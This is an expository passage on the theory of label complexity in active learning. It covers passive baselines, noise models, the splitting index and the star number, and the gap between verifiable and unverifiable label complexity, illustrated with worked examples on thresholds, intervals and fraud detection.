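# Label Complexity of Active Learning and the Limits on What Selection Can Save

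## Labels, noise and the passive baseline

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples a human expert labels. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, such as e-mails that somebody has marked as spam or scans on which a doctor has noted a tumour. Examples are often cheap to collect but expensive to label. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, describes sorting web pages into news and everything else, where a crawler gathers millions of pages quickly but a person has to read each page to label it. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, reports that labelling the roughly 15 million images in ImageNet took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years. Labels cost more where only a specialist can provide them, as in medicine.

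Active learning theory studies how many labels an algorithm can save by choosing which examples to have labelled. Hanneke describes decades of applications in which active learning reached the usual accuracy with fewer labels, equally many in which the same methods brought no benefit, and some in which they did worse than labelling examples at random. Mathematical analysis can distinguish failures caused by a poor method from those caused by a problem on which every method would fail. The known savings range from exponential to none, depending on the kind of rule the algorithm has to learn, where the examples come from, how reliable the expert is and what the algorithm may ask.

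### Items, classifiers and error

An item is anything that needs a label, such as a page, a scan or an essay. Items come from a fixed data distribution, and most of the theory allows only two labels, 0 and 1. Experts are sometimes unsure or make mistakes, so the theory uses η(x), the probability that the expert labels item x as 1. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every item, and its error rate is the probability that it disagrees with the expert about a new item from the distribution. The expert's answers are the only standard of truth, so a classifier with an error rate of zero repeats any mistake the expert makes consistently.

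The learner (the algorithm that produces a classifier) works with a fixed set of candidate rules, the hypothesis class. The simplest class consists of thresholds, which label an item 1 if the number attached to it is at least some cut-off w and 0 otherwise. The best classifier in the class has an error rate of ν, the best-in-class error, which may or may not be zero. The learner succeeds if its classifier has an error rate of at most ν + ε, where ε is the excess error the user will tolerate. Since items arrive at random, an unlucky sample can mislead any learner, so the user also sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner's error rate has to be within one percentage point of the best classifier's in at least 95 runs out of 100.

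Label complexity is the number of labels this takes. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define it in the worst case as the smallest label budget with which some algorithm succeeds on every combination of data and expert that the assumptions allow. Most of the bounds below are worst-case bounds, so a particular data set can need fewer labels.

Richer classes need more labels. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. Counting the rules would not work, because even the class of thresholds is infinite. Thresholds have d = 1, because they can give a single item either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two items 1 and the larger 0. Intervals, which label everything between two cut-offs 1, have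 d = 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points but not the middle one. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3.

### Passive and active protocols

In passive learning, or ordinary supervised learning, the learner draws items at random and an expert labels all of them. The theory measures every saving against this baseline. In active learning the learner first receives a large pool of unlabelled items. It requests the label of one item, uses the answer to pick the next, and stops when the budget runs out. In some tasks the items arrive one at a time in a stream instead. *Binary Classification* (Jamieson, Cano and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter, which must decide as each message arrives whether to show it to the user and ask for a label. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015) point out that any stream method also works on a pool. A pool method may not work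 on a stream, because it may need items that have not yet arrived. In both settings the learner can ask only about items that the distribution produces. Asking about items the learner makes up itself is called a membership query.

An active learner can always imitate a passive one by requesting labels for the first n items it sees, so the best active method never needs more labels than the best passive one. The open question is how many fewer it needs.

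Label complexity does not count unlabelled items. Hanneke and Yang even assume an unlimited supply of them, and expect their own methods to use a very large number. A method with small label complexity may therefore still need a lot of work to collect the pool and to scan it for the next item to label.

### The threshold example

Suppose each item is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expert labels each one without error by whether it falls above or below an unknown cut-off w, and the user wants an error rate of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence.

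The passive learner asks for labels on n random items and returns the smallest item labelled 1 as its cut-off. It mislabels only the items between the true cut-off w and the returned one. It fails only if that gap is wider than 0.001, which means none of the n items fell in the stretch of width 0.001 just above w. Each item misses that stretch with probability 0.999, so all n miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ. This is about 0.05 at n = 3,000, so random labelling needs about 3,000 labels.

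The active learner draws the same 3,000 items, leaves them unlabelled and sorts them by size. Their hidden labels are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, and the change can fall in any of 3,001 places. The learner asks for the label of the middle item. A 0 means the change is in the upper half and a 1 means it is in the lower half, so each answer halves the number of places left. Since 2¹¹ is 2,048 and 2¹² is 4,096, 12 answers are always enough. The learner then knows all 3,000 labels after asking for only 12, and it returns the same classifier as the passive learner, with the same guarantee.

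The gap widens as the target error rate ε shrinks. For an error rate of 0.0001, the passive learner needs about 30,000 labels and binary search needs 15. The passive count grows with 1/ε and the active count with log(1/ε), and a gap of that form is called exponential savings. In this example, the savings are only slightly smaller when the items arrive in a stream. If the 3,000 items arrive in random order and the learner asks for a label only when earlier answers don't determine it, it asks about 16 times on average for a cut-off near the middle of the range.

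This example favours active learning because the expert never errs and the items lie on a line, so one answer determines the labels of hundreds of others. Zhu observes that gains of this size usually appear only with fairly simple classes and favourable noise.

### The passive baseline without noise

Jamieson and colleagues extend the argument that gave 3,000 labels to finite classes in the realizable case, where some classifier in the class makes no errors (ν = 0). A single label that contradicts a classifier then rules it out for good. A classifier with an error rate above ε agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and with n of them with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). In a class of N members, the chance that any such classifier survives is therefore at most N·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives n = ln(N/δ)/ε. For 1,000 evenly spaced cut-offs,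 ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 9,900 labels. This is more than three times the direct calculation because the formula adds up the risk from every cut-off separately, even though a label that rules out one cut-off also rules out those farther from the true one on the same side.

For infinite classes, the VC dimension d replaces ln N, and the baseline becomes about d/ε labels, ignoring constants, logarithms and the term that depends on δ. A standard construction shows why the baseline depends on d. Take d items that the class can label in every possible way, spread a total probability of 4ε evenly over them, and put the remaining probability on one other item. The label of one rare item then gives no information about the others. A learner that has seen fewer than half of the rare items must guess the labels of the rest, which have a total probability of at least 2ε. Half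 of those guesses are wrong on average, so its average error rate is at least ε. A random draw lands on a rare item with probability 4ε, so seeing half of them takes about d/(8ε) draws. An active learner would pick the d rare items out of the pool and request only d labels.

The exact figure took a long time to establish, as *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) recounts. The most natural method returns any classifier in the class that fits all the labels. In the worst case, this method and every other that must return a member of the class need an extra logarithmic factor of labels. Learners that may combine several classifiers into one can learn with (d + ln(1/δ))/ε labels, up to a constant factor, which matches the lower bound.

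### Why a small difference costs 1/ε²

When the expert is unreliable or no classifier in the class is perfect, a single contradicting label doesn't rule a classifier out, because even the best classifier disagrees with some labels. The learner instead has to compare how often classifiers disagree with the labels.

Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 10%, another has 11%, and they disagree on 20% of items. Labels on the items where they agree don't help choose between them. Where they disagree, exactly one is wrong, and the one-point overall gap means the better classifier is right on 52.5% of those items. Choosing between them is then like deciding which way a coin is biased when it lands heads 52.5% of the time. After m tosses, the expected lead of heads over tails is 0.05m and the typical random swing is √m, so the lead doesn't match the swing until m = 400. For the better classifier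 to be ahead 95% of the time takes about 1,080 disagreements. Only one random item in five is a disagreement, so this requires about 5,400 random labels.

Let p be the share of items on which the two classifiers disagree and ε the difference in their error rates. On the items where they disagree, the better classifier is right with probability 1/2 + ε/(2p). Identifying it takes about (p/ε)² labels on those items, which requires about p/ε² labels if items are drawn at random. If ε is halved and p stays the same, both numbers quadruple.

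The probability p that two classifiers disagree is at most the sum of their error rates, because one of them errs on every disagreement. If one is the best in the class, with error at most ν, and the other is worse by ε, that sum is at most 2ν + ε. Substituting this into p/ε² and accounting for the richness d of the class gives a passive baseline of about d(ν + ε)/ε² labels for the agnostic case, where the bound ν is the only assumption. Hanneke and colleagues give nearly matching upper and lower bounds of this form. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1,000 labels for ν = 0 and 11,000 for ν = 0.1. With ε = 0.005, it gives 2,000 and 42,000.

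### Four kinds of expert

The agnostic figure applies when nothing is known about the errors. Two well-studied assumptions about noise lie between it and the realizable case. The formula p/ε² fits all four settings, which Hanneke and Yang define side by side. The settings differ in p, the largest share of items on which the best classifier and one that is worse by ε can disagree.

In the **realizable** case, some classifier in the class labels every item correctly. For example, if a clerk marks every invoice above a fixed sum for a second signature and never makes a mistake, a threshold on the sum reproduces the clerk's decisions exactly. A classifier with error rate ε disagrees with the correct one on a share ε of the items, so p = ε and the passive baseline is d/ε.

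Under **Massart noise**, also called bounded noise, the clerk occasionally presses the wrong key, on easy and hard invoices alike. The best possible classifier is still in the class, and the clerk's label contradicts it on each item with probability at most β, where β is below one half. Wherever a rival disagrees with the best classifier, the best one is right with probability at least 1 − β. If the rival's excess error is ε, the probability p that the two disagree is therefore at most ε/(1 − 2β), which gives a passive baseline of d/((1 − 2β)ε) labels. Errors on 5% of invoices raise the number of labels by only about a tenth, and errors on 40% multiply it by five. In both cases the number grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

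**Tsybakov noise** limits how many items are close calls. The share of items with η(x) within γ of one half is at most a constant times γ^(α/(1−α)), with α between 0 and 1, and the class is again assumed to contain the best possible classifier. For example, a teacher grading essays pass or fail may always give the same verdict on excellent and hopeless essays, but vary on those near the pass mark and be no better than a coin toss on the mark itself. No β below one half bounds the noise in these verdicts, so the Massart condition fails, but the Tsybakov condition can still hold if few essays are near the mark. A larger α means fewer close calls, and as α approaches 1 the setting approaches Massart noise.

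Suppose essay quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the chance of a pass equals the quality. The share of essays whose chance of a pass is within γ of ½ is then 2γ, which corresponds to α = ½. A classifier that puts the pass mark at 0.6 instead of 0.5 disagrees with the best classifier on a tenth of the essays, but its error rate is only 0.01 higher because the teacher is nearly undecided about those essays. In general, if the error rate is ε higher, the share of disputed essays p is about ε^α, and the baseline is about d/ε^(2−α). Some papers use κ = 1/α instead, which turns the baseline into d/ε^(2−1/κ).

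The agnostic setting covers careless, biased and hostile experts, and also experts whose labels have no noise but that no classifier in the hypothesis class can match exactly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the noiseless case. A detailed scan and the patient's record may together settle whether an abnormality is present, but by a rule too complex for the class.

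Even when an expert is consistent, always giving the same item the same label, the number of labels passive learning needs still grows with 1/ε² for any class in which two rules can differ on unlimitedly many items, such as thresholds. Where two rules can differ on at most K items, Ben-David and colleagues reduce this number to roughly K^(1/3)/ε for small d. To show that learning from a consistent expert can still take more labels than the realizable rate, they take a large set of rare items and fix each item's label with one toss of a slightly biased coin. A learner that has seen only some of these items cannot tell the fixed labels from noise.

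For d = 1 and ε = 0.01, with constants and logarithms left out, the passive baselines compare as follows.

| Setting | Share p that a rival worse by ε can dispute | Passive labels | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | ε | 1/ε | 100 |
| Massart, β = 0.4 | ε/(1 − 2β) | 1/((1 − 2β)ε) | 500 |
| Tsybakov, α = ½ | about ε^α | 1/ε^(2−α) | 1,000 |
| Agnostic, ν = 0.25 | up to 2ν + ε | (ν + ε)/ε² | 2,600 |

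The teacher in the essay example has a best-in-class error of exactly 0.25 and so fits both of the last two rows. An active method that needed 1,000 labels for this teacher would appear to save more than half the labels compared with the agnostic figure, but it would save none compared with the Tsybakov baseline.

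## Problems where selection saves nothing

In the threshold example, every label halves the number of places where the cut-off can be. In some problems, no label is that informative, and the learner has to request labels for almost every item.

### One positive among a thousand

Suppose a bank knows that at most one of its 1,000 accounts is fraudulent. An investigator can check one account at a time and never makes a mistake. The hypothesis class has 1,001 rules, one that clears every account and 1,000 that each flag a single account. If all accounts are equally likely to come up, each has a probability of 0.001, so a learner has to find exactly the right rule to get an error rate below 0.001.

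Checking an innocent account eliminates only the rule that flags it. Suppose each of the 1,000 accounts is equally likely to be the fraudulent one. After m checks, the learner has found the fraud with probability m/1,000. Otherwise it has to guess among the remaining 1,000 − m accounts, which are still equally likely. Its total chance of being right is therefore (m + 1)/1,000, whichever accounts it checks. It needs 499 checks to be right half the time and 949 to be right 95% of the time. By comparison, binary search would find a cut-off among 1,000 possible places with 10 labels.

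A passive learner needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95% confidence, because it often draws an account it has already seen. The active learner saves about two thirds of the labels. With 10,000 accounts, both numbers grow tenfold and the saving is still two thirds. Label complexity theory leaves out constant factors like this one and covers only whether the saving grows as the target error rate shrinks, and in this problem it does not.

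Tolerating a few mistakes doesn't change the pattern. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, notes that a learner allowed to mislabel k of m items can still need a number of labels proportional to m/k. Suppose 1,000 accounts are divided into known blocks of ten, and fraud always affects a whole block. A learner that may get nine accounts wrong then has to search 100 blocks instead of 1,000 accounts. At a target error rate of ε, the hard case has about 1/ε blocks, each with a probability just above ε, so the learner needs about 1/ε labels.

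### Intervals and halfspaces

Many ordinary hypothesis classes, such as intervals, contain the fraud problem. If we cut the line into about 1/ε stretches of equal probability, then for each stretch there is an interval that covers it and nothing else. A learner looking for a short interval, like the investigator, may therefore have to check nearly every stretch. Moving from thresholds to intervals only doubles the VC dimension and roughly doubles the number of labels passive learning needs, but it raises the number an active learner needs in the worst case from about log(1/ε) to about 1/ε.

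Halfspaces in two or more dimensions, which label everything on one side of a line or plane 1, have the same difficulty. Dasgupta shows this by placing the items on a circle. Each item lies outside the straight line between its two neighbours, so some line separates it from all the others. If the correct line may cut off any one of m points or none of them, the learner needs all m labels to tell these cases apart. If the items are spread over the circle with any density, short arcs replace the points and the learner needs about 1/ε labels. The argument also works on a sphere in higher dimensions.

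Some halfspaces are much easier to learn than others. Suppose the correct line cuts off 10% of the circle and the learner has a pool of 3,000 items. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes a method that first asks for the labels of random items until it has seen both a 0 and a 1, which takes about 10 labels on average here. The label changes exactly once in each direction around the circle between the known 1 and the known 0, so two binary searches find the boundaries with at most 12 labels each. In general, if the smaller side has probability i, the method needs about 1/i labels for the random step and a number proportional to log(1/ε) for the searches. The total is high only when i is close to ε.

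On the circle, hard targets are rare enough to ignore. Dasgupta shows that if the target is equally likely to be any of the labellings that a line can produce on m points, the average number of labels grows only with log m. But for the class of all rules that label exactly d of m items 1, where d is at least 2 and m at least 2d, he shows that every strategy needs at least m/8 labels on average.

### The splitting index

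The number of labels needed depends on the target and the distribution as well as the class, so Dasgupta introduced a measure that takes all three into account. He defines the distance between two classifiers as the probability that they disagree on a random item. The learner keeps a version space, which is the set of classifiers that fit every label so far. In the realizable case this set always contains the correct classifier, so the learner can return any member once no two are more than ε apart. Until then, it must eliminate the pairs that are more than ε apart. A label eliminates a pair if it contradicts at least one of the two classifiers. Counting pairs is more useful than counting classifiers, because a label can eliminate many nearly identical classifiers and still leave the two most distant ones.

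The definition has two steps:

- Let Q be a finite collection of pairs of classifiers, each pair more than ε apart. An item x ρ-splits Q if its label will remove at least a share ρ of the pairs, whichever label it turns out to be. Equivalently, at most (1 − ρ)|Q| pairs have both members labelling x 1, and at most (1 − ρ)|Q| have both members labelling it 0.
- A set S of classifiers is (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable if, for every such collection Q drawn from S, a random item ρ-splits Q with probability at least τ.

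The number ρ measures how good the best available questions are, and τ measures how easy it is to find one in the pool. In the fraud problem, with ε just below 0.001, the rule that clears every account forms 1,000 pairs, one with each rule that flags a single account. If the expert answers "innocent", that eliminates only one of these pairs, so ρ can't exceed 1/1,000.

For thresholds, ρ is 1/2 for every ε. The learner can sort the pairs by their lower cut-off and ask about an item just above the median lower cut-off, close enough to be below the upper cut-off of every pair in the second half. If the label is 0, the true cut-off is higher than the item, which eliminates the lower member of every pair in the first half. If it is 1, the true cut-off is no higher than the item, which eliminates the upper member of every pair in the second half. The suitable items form an interval of probability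 ε, so τ equals ε.

A small ρ implies a lower bound on labels. If a set of classifiers is not (ρ, ε, τ)-splittable, there is a collection of pairs for which good questions, those that remove at least a share ρ of the pairs whatever the answer, turn up with probability below τ. A learner that draws fewer than 1/τ unlabelled items then has at least a 25% chance of finding no good question, in which case it needs at least 1/ρ labels for some target in the set. So a learner that succeeds on every target in the set with more than 75% confidence needs at least 1/τ unlabelled items or at least 1/ρ labels. Dasgupta states this for an error rate of ε. *Splitting Index* (Duan, 2017), a set of lecture notes, uses ε/2, which is safer because a classifier halfway between two others slightly more than ε apart would be within ε of both.

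The matching upper bound comes from an algorithm that works in rounds. It replaces the class with a finite set of representatives and lists all pairs that are more than 1/2 apart. It then repeatedly draws a batch of unlabelled items and gets a label for the one that splits the remaining pairs best. The round ends when no pairs are left. The next round repeats this for pairs more than 1/4 apart, then 1/8, and so on down to ε. Each label removes at least a share ρ of the pairs, so a round that starts with |Q| pairs needs at most ln|Q|/ρ labels. Since ln|Q| is proportional to d·log(1/ε), the whole procedure takes about d/ρ labels and 1/ε + d/(ρτ) unlabelled items, ignoring logarithms.

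Duan explains that the algorithm doesn't look for pairs ε apart from the start because ρ may be very small at that scale across a large class, whereas each round only has to deal with classifiers near the target. Dasgupta calls the algorithm "hopelessly intractable" and uses it only to prove the bound. The bound is never much worse than the passive baseline, because a random item separates any pair more than ε apart with probability above ε, so ρ can always be at least about ε.

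### One class on three distributions

For planes through the origin in three dimensions, the saving depends heavily on how the items are distributed. Dasgupta finds that ρ is 1/8 at every sufficiently small ε if the items are spread evenly over a sphere around the origin. The number of labels then grows as log(1/ε), up to further logarithmic factors, which is an exponential saving.

Now suppose the items are spread evenly over a circle one unit above the origin. A tilted plane through the origin can cut any short arc off this circle, just as a line can in two dimensions. ρ then falls to about ε, and active learning saves no labels on the hard targets.

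In the third distribution, one item in a million comes from a second circle at the height of the origin, and the rest come from the raised circle. Any plane that cuts a short arc off the raised circle divides the second circle exactly in half, so a learner with enough items from the second circle can find both boundaries there by binary search. The midpoints of the two halves then show where to look on the raised circle for an item with each label. Starting from those two items, the learner finds the boundaries on the raised circle by binary search too, so the total number of labels grows only with log(1/ε).

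The learner needs a very large pool to do this. It has to collect about a million items to see one from the second circle. A pool of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none, and the learner then needs about 1/ε labels as before. The splitting index captures both cases because ρ depends on τ. If τ is large, ρ is only about ε, but ρ is a constant if τ is one in a million, which is the probability of drawing one of the rare items. Label complexity doesn't count unlabeled items, so by that measure alone the problem looks easy.

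### The star number

For learners that have to work on any distribution, Hanneke and Yang use a measure that doesn't depend on the distribution, called the star number s. It is the largest number of items x₁, …, x_s for which the class contains a classifier h₀ and other classifiers h₁, …, h_s such that each hᵢ disagrees with h₀ on xᵢ and on none of the other listed items. The fraud problem has such a set of 1,000 items, where h₀ is the rule that clears every account. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, s is infinite.

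For thresholds, s = 2. With one item on each side of the cut-off, moving the cut-off past either item changes that item's label and leaves the other's unchanged. With three items, at least two are on the same side, and the cut-off can't pass the farther one without also passing the nearer one.

The star number s is infinite for intervals, because an interval can contain any single item and exclude all the others. It is also infinite for axis-aligned rectangles and for halfspaces in two or more dimensions, because they can reproduce this arrangement.

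Intervals of width at least w, where 0 < w < 1, on items between 0 and 1 are an intermediate case. If the items are slightly more than w/2 apart, an interval of width w centred on one of them contains no other, and about 2/w items fit into the range. Not many more can fit, because isolating an item requires its two neighbours to be more than w apart. Hanneke and Yang show that s is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. For w = 0.1, s is between 20 and 22.

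The star number is at least as large as the VC dimension, because any set of items that the class can label in every possible way is also a star. It can be far larger, as it is for intervals.

Hanneke and Yang use s to bound the number of labels Λ that the best active learner needs in the realizable case, on the worst combination of distribution and target. For ε below 1/9 and δ below 1/3, and up to constant factors, they prove

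max{ min(s, 1/ε), d, log min(1/ε, N) } ≤ Λ ≤ min{ s, d/ε, s·d/log s } · log(1/ε),

where N is the number of classifiers in the class, which may be infinite. The first term on the left is the fraud problem played on the points of a star. The second is the cost of d items whose labels give no information about each other, and the third is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to tell the candidates apart. The failure probability δ appears on neither side, although the passive baseline does depend on it.

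A small s keeps the number of labels low for the learner in the stream example, which asks for a label only if the earlier ones don't determine it. Call an item among the first m "critical" if the labels of the other m − 1 don't determine its label. For every critical item, some classifier agrees with the correct one on all the others and differs on that item alone, so the critical items form a star and there are at most s of them. Since the order is random, the learner needs the m-th label with probability at most s/m. Adding this up over n items gives at most about s·ln n labels on average, which for thresholds and 3,000 items is the 16 labels of the stream example.

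The size n of a sufficient sample is proportional to d/ε, ignoring logarithms, so the number of labels grows with log(1/ε) when the star number s is finite. When s is infinite, the number of labels grows at least as fast as 1/ε, the passive rate. Active learning therefore guarantees exponential savings on every distribution exactly when s is finite. No class has a worst-case label complexity that grows at a rate between these two, such as the square root of 1/ε.

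For intervals with a minimum width of 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the lower bound is about 20 labels and the upper bound about 100, ignoring constants. The passive baseline d/ε is 2,000. But a finite star number s only helps once ε is below about 1/s. If the minimum width is 0.0001, s is about 20,000, and at ε = 0.001 the lower bound is 1,000 labels, the same as when intervals can have any width.

The star number also measures how hard a class is to teach. Suppose a teacher knows the correct classifier and picks labelled items to show to a student, who discards every classifier that doesn't fit them. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of items that lets the student work out all the remaining labels. For a threshold, two items are enough, one on each side of the cut-off. If none of the 1,000 accounts is fraudulent, the teacher has to show all of them.

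Hanneke and Yang prove that the worst-case teaching dimension on m items is the smaller of m and the star number s. If a teaching set is minimal, removing any item allows a classifier that is wrong on that item and right on the others, so the set is a star. In the worst case, a learner that chooses which items to label therefore needs at most a logarithmic factor more labels than a teacher who knows the correct classifier.

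Several older measures have the same worst case. Hanneke and Yang show that when unlabelled items are unlimited, the maximum of 1/ρ, rounded down, over distributions and targets is the smaller of s and 1/ε. The disagreement coefficient, which measures how widely classifiers close to the best one disagree, has the same maximum without the rounding. The version space compression set size, which is the smallest number of labelled items that rules out as many classifiers as the whole sample, has the same worst case as the teaching dimension. Researchers had developed these measures for different algorithms, and in some cases nobody had managed to prove a formal relation between them.

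### What a fixed distribution changes

Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, observe that only a fairly limited family of classes has a finite star number. They also show that a learner that can construct its own items can beat the lower bound for halfspaces in the plane, though not for intervals. Because the star number describes the worst distribution, a learner restricted to the pool can still do well with an infinite star number if the distribution is favourable, as with planes through the origin and items spread evenly over a sphere.

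A smooth distribution does not guarantee that selection saves labels. Even if the items are spread evenly over a circle, a line that need not pass through the origin can cut off a short arc. Intervals have the same problem under any distribution with a density, because some short interval always has probability ε. For selection to help here, the learner also needs some assurance about the target, for example that the interval covers at least a tenth of the items. Dasgupta shows that random sampling then finds the interval with at most a few dozen labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that ρ is at least 1/32 after that.

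A method designed for the worst distribution can also waste labels on an easy one. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) illustrates this with a class of N classifiers and two groups of items. The first group has one item for each classifier, and finding the correct classifier from these items is like the fraud problem. The second group has only log₂ N items, and their labels give the number of the correct classifier in binary. With N = 1,024, ten labels from the second group are enough to identify it. Methods that request a label for any item on which the remaining classifiers disagree treat the two groups alike, so they choose almost at random among 1,034 items and take about 100 labels to reach the first one from the second group.

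Price and Zhou's algorithm looks for the most informative items in the particular distribution it is given. When the learner knows the distribution and may ask about any item, the algorithm needs at most about log N times as many labels as the best possible method, where N here is the number of classifiers needed to approximate the whole class. Price and Zhou also prove that getting within a much smaller factor of the best method on every problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. They leave open how well the result carries over to a learner with only a finite pool.

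## Finding a good classifier versus proving that it is good

A learner can find a good classifier long before anyone can verify that it is good. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, therefore define two label complexities for the realizable case. The verifiable label complexity is the number of labels the learner needs to return a classifier and a bound on its error rate such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is correct and at most ε. The unverifiable label complexity is the number it needs to return a classifier whose error rate is at most ε with the same probability, whether or not anyone can verify this from the labels.

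A learner that decides when to stop needs the verifiable number of labels, because it has to know that the error is small. The unverifiable number is never larger. In passive learning the two usually differ by a constant factor, but in active learning the unverifiable number can grow with log(1/ε) while the verifiable number grows with 1/ε.

### An interval that may be empty

Suppose items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the expert labels an item 1 if it falls inside an unknown interval, which may be empty. The learner returns the shortest interval that contains every item it has seen labeled 1, or the empty interval if it has seen none. This classifier is wrong only on the parts of the true interval it leaves out, so its error rate is at most the width of the true interval.

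Suppose the true interval is 0.05 wide and the target error rate is 0.001, with 95% confidence. A passive learner that uses this rule leaves out a strip at each end of the interval, and it needs about 4,750 random labels to bring the total width of the two strips below 0.001. The active learner draws 4,750 unlabeled items and uses the same method as for lines on the circle. It needs 20 random labels on average to find a 1, then at most 13 for each of the two binary searches. These labels, about 46 in total, determine the rest of the 4,750, so the active learner returns the same classifier as the passive learner.

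At that point the learner can also prove that the classifier is good, because the ends of the true interval must lie in two known gaps. The learner can use unlabelled items to see how small those gaps are.

If the true interval is empty, the classifier is correct before the first label. But to certify an error rate of 0.001, the learner has to rule out every interval wider than 0.001, as in the fraud problem. Balcan and colleagues conclude that certification takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. For example, an interval of width 0.002 has a 37% chance of containing none of 500 random items, so a learner that has seen 500 random labels, all of them 0, cannot tell whether the interval is empty or has that width.

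### Constants that depend on the target

These 46 labels are consistent with the worst-case lower bound of about 1/ε for intervals. Finding a first point labeled 1 takes about 1/w labels, where w is the width of the interval, and this number does not depend on ε. The table gives the average number of labels needed to reach a good enough classifier, counting the maximum number of labels for each binary search.

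| True width w | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 36 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 126 | 132 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1,032 |
| Passive, for widths well above ε | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |

For an interval of any fixed width, the number of labels needed barely rises once ε is smaller than the width. For any fixed ε, an interval only slightly wider than ε still takes about 1/ε labels. A single bound that covers all widths therefore grows with 1/ε, even if the learner doesn't have to prove that its classifier is good. Balcan and colleagues note that the difference between the two label complexities disappears if bounds are not allowed to depend on the target and the distribution. Hanneke and Yang name allowing this dependence as one way around the worst-case results, and restricting the data distribution as another.

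### An advantage for every class, in the limit

Balcan and colleagues prove that the gain extends far beyond intervals. Their theorem covers any class of finite VC dimension d, any data distribution and any passive learner. If S(ε) is the number of labels the passive learner needs for a given target, then some active learner needs only o(S(ε/4)) labels for every target on which S(ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks. This means that the ratio of the active count to S(ε/4) tends to zero. Since a constant times d/ε labels is enough for passive learning at a fixed δ, the active count is o(1/ε). The theorem assumes the realizable case and an unlimited supply of unlabelled items, and the active learner may be designed for the particular distribution.

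The saving is exponential for many classes. Balcan and colleagues show this for unions of at most k intervals under any distribution, for decision trees on evenly spread items, and for halfspaces on a sphere with evenly spread items, even if the hyperplane doesn't pass through the origin. For halfspaces, the constant grows as the smaller side of the hyperplane shrinks.

Their proofs divide the class into subclasses, such as the empty interval and all other intervals. A separate learner works on each subclass, and subclasses later in the list get a smaller share of the budget. The procedure then compares the resulting classifiers in pairs on fresh items where the two disagree, and returns the one with the fewest mistakes in its worst comparison. The method is general but uses many labels. For a non-empty interval and δ = 0.05, the bound is at least 2,928 labels, while the direct method above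 needed 46.

Some problems allow only a small gain. Balcan and colleagues construct one in which the items are the nodes of an infinite tree, and the correct classifier gives the label 1 only to the nodes on a single path down from the root. The VC dimension is 1. They choose the branching so that, for example, a node with a probability of one in a million has 999 siblings. Finding which of these 1,000 nodes is on the path is the fraud problem with 1,000 accounts. Each deeper level contains a larger fraud problem, so no single constant is large enough for every level. Learning on this tree takes about 1/√ε labels, and other trees bring the number as close to 1/ε as desired. Unfavourable distributions create the same problem for halfspaces in the plane and for axis-aligned rectangles.

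### Turning a passive learner into an active one

The learner in this theorem depends heavily on the data distribution, which is rarely known. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) removes this dependence with a procedure called an activizer. It takes any passive algorithm and a label budget, infers many labels from the few it requests, and trains the passive algorithm on the enlarged sample.

A simple version spends half the budget on random items and discards the classifiers that don't fit. It then goes through new items like the stream learner in the threshold example, requesting only the labels it can't infer, and adds the inferred labels to the sample. With thresholds and a budget of 100, the first 50 labels leave a gap around the cut-off that contains about 4% of items on average. The other 50 labels are enough to get through about 1,250 new items, and the passive algorithm learns from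 all of these.

When the target is an empty interval, this simple version saves no labels. After 50 labels of 0, any unlabelled item could still lie inside a very short interval, so the remaining classifiers disagree about every unlabelled item. Hanneke proves that the simple version improves every passive algorithm only if, for every target and distribution, the probability of the region where classifiers near the target disagree shrinks to zero as those classifiers get closer to the target.

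His full procedure also uses a second item. Suppose 100 random labels have all been 0, x is a new item, and x₁ is another random item. Some remaining interval contains x and another contains x₁. An interval that contained both would also contain everything between them, and the chance that none of the 100 labelled items lies there is only about 2%. So for nearly every x₁, labelling x as 1 would force x₁ to be 0, while labelling x as 0 would leave both labels possible for x₁. The procedure infers the label for x that leaves both possible, which is 0 here. It requests a label only if, for at least half of the second items, the remaining classifiers can label the pair in all four ways.

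Richer classes need a group of up to d items in place of x₁. The right group size depends on the unknown target, so the procedure tries every size from 0 to d, trains the passive algorithm on each resulting sample, and uses the last third of the budget to compare the classifiers.

An inferred label can be wrong. If the true interval is 0.002 wide and lies between two labelled 0s, the procedure infers 0 for the items inside it, and the learner can't detect the mistake from the labels it has. For each fixed target, the inferences become correct once the budget is large enough, but the learner can't tell when it is.

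Hanneke proves that this procedure works for every class of finite VC dimension and every passive algorithm. As ε shrinks, the number of labels the active learner needs becomes a vanishing fraction of the number the passive algorithm needs, with an error rate larger by at most a constant factor. This holds for every target and distribution for which the passive count is finite and grows faster than any power of log(1/ε). The theorem assumes the realizable case, but Hanneke has since established an advantage without that assumption in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*.

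### Four possible learning curves

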